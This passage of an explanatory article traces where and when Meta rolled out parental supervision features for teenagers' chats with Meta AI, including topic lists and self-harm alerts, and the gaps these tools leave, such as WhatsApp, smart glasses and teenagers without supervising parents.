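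The July launch was narrower than 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* suggested. The article lists Instagram, Facebook and Meta's virtual-reality service, Horizon. Meta's announcement mentioned only parents using Instagram supervision, and the October extension would have made little sense if the alerts had already covered Facebook. 9to5Mac may have taken its list from the services on which Meta offers supervision.

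It is less clear whether Meta sends alerts about chats in the separate Meta AI app. Scripps News' wording could refer to the app or only to the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram. When Meta extended supervision to the app, Hutchinson mentioned topics and Limited Content but not alerts.

### Did the worldwide launches happen?

In April, Meta said the topic list would reach supervising parents globally "in the coming weeks", and in July it promised to make the chat alerts available globally by the end of the year.

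The topic list took longer. Meta switched it on in Japan only on 5 October, more than 23 weeks after the April launch, for Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and the Meta AI app together. Other countries may have got it sooner. CoRRiENTE and MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) both described the October launch in the Meta AI app as global, so the topic list was probably available in most of the world by then.

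That probably includes the EU, but neither article names an EU country. Meta named the EU when it brought the search alerts there in May, but it doesn't seem to have done so for the topic list or the chat alerts. A parent in Germany or Spain would have to open Family Center to be sure.

| Tool | First launch | Later steps | Worldwide by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alerts on Instagram | US, UK, Australia and Canada, due in early March | EU, Brazil and India in May | Yes, since 13 August |
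| Topic list on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram | US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil, 23 April | Japan, 5 October | Probably, though the EU is unconfirmed |
| Supervision in the Meta AI app | Announced as global, 5 October | None announced | Probably, though the EU is unconfirmed |
| Alerts about chats with Meta AI | US, UK, Australia and Canada, 16 July | Apparently Facebook supervision, 29 October | Not confirmed |

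Meta does not seem to have announced a worldwide launch of the chat alerts by early December, when it still had a few weeks left before its deadline. The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) gives the same four countries and the same deadline as Meta.

CoRRiENTE's October article described the chat alerts as still in development, with details to come. This is weak evidence about whether Japan had them yet, because the wording closely matches Meta's announcement from April, when nobody had them, and the article may have reused that description.

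Meta's commitments to protect teenagers under the August settlement apply only in the US for now, according to *Meta's latest teen safety commitments are US-only (for now)* (Holt, 2026), although the British government wants time limits too.

### What the tools still miss

WhatsApp is the largest gap among Meta's own apps. Meta AI is available there, as Common Sense Media noted when it tested the assistant, but Meta didn't name WhatsApp among the apps covered by the topic list and the chat alerts. In May 2026, the menu on the Family Center page *Facebook and Messenger* listed supervision for Instagram, Facebook, and Meta's virtual-reality products, Horizon and Quest, but not for WhatsApp. Meta apparently doesn't alert parents about what a teenager tells Meta AI on WhatsApp, though it may use WhatsApp to alert them about the teenager's searches on Instagram.

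The Family Center menu didn't list Meta's smart glasses either, and Meta didn't mention them in its launch announcements for the topic list and the chat alerts. A teenager can ask Meta AI a question aloud through the glasses, but it isn't clear whether that question would appear in the topic list or could trigger an alert. The gap could grow if Meta brings Muse, its personal AI agent, to the glasses within months, as CoRRiENTE reports it plans to. Meta hasn't explained whether teenagers will be able to use Muse or how supervision would work with it.

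Meta's announcements also don't cover chats that a user deletes or private chats that leave no history. The topic software and the self-harm detector couldn't work if Meta let teenagers use a mode in which its systems can't read the messages. If its systems can read them, Meta could send alerts about chats that don't appear in the history, and teenagers should know that.

Teenagers without a supervising parent are a much bigger group, and probably include most of those on Instagram. They still get the 13+ setting and the referrals to helplines, but no parent gets an alert, whatever the teenager writes. According to Brunskill, the European Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2026 that the parental controls on Facebook and Instagram were too difficult to use. If the Commission is right, that difficulty is keeping some families from getting the alerts.

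The teenagers without supervision may also include many of those who most need help. A 16-year-old who can't talk to her parents has little reason to accept their invitation, and parents who are struggling themselves may never send one. If so, the alerts would reach the families they help least, but nobody outside Meta can check this.

Teenagers who have given Meta an adult's birth date have no supervising parent to alert. Even if Meta's age-estimation software identifies them as teenagers and moves them into Teen Accounts, their parents won't get alerts until the parent and teenager both agree to supervision.

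Australia has banned social media for under-16s, RTTNews notes, so the chat alerts there cover only 16- and 17-year-olds with Teen Accounts. An Australian 14-year-old who still uses Instagram has probably given a false age. If so, Meta AI treats her as an adult and her parents get no alert.
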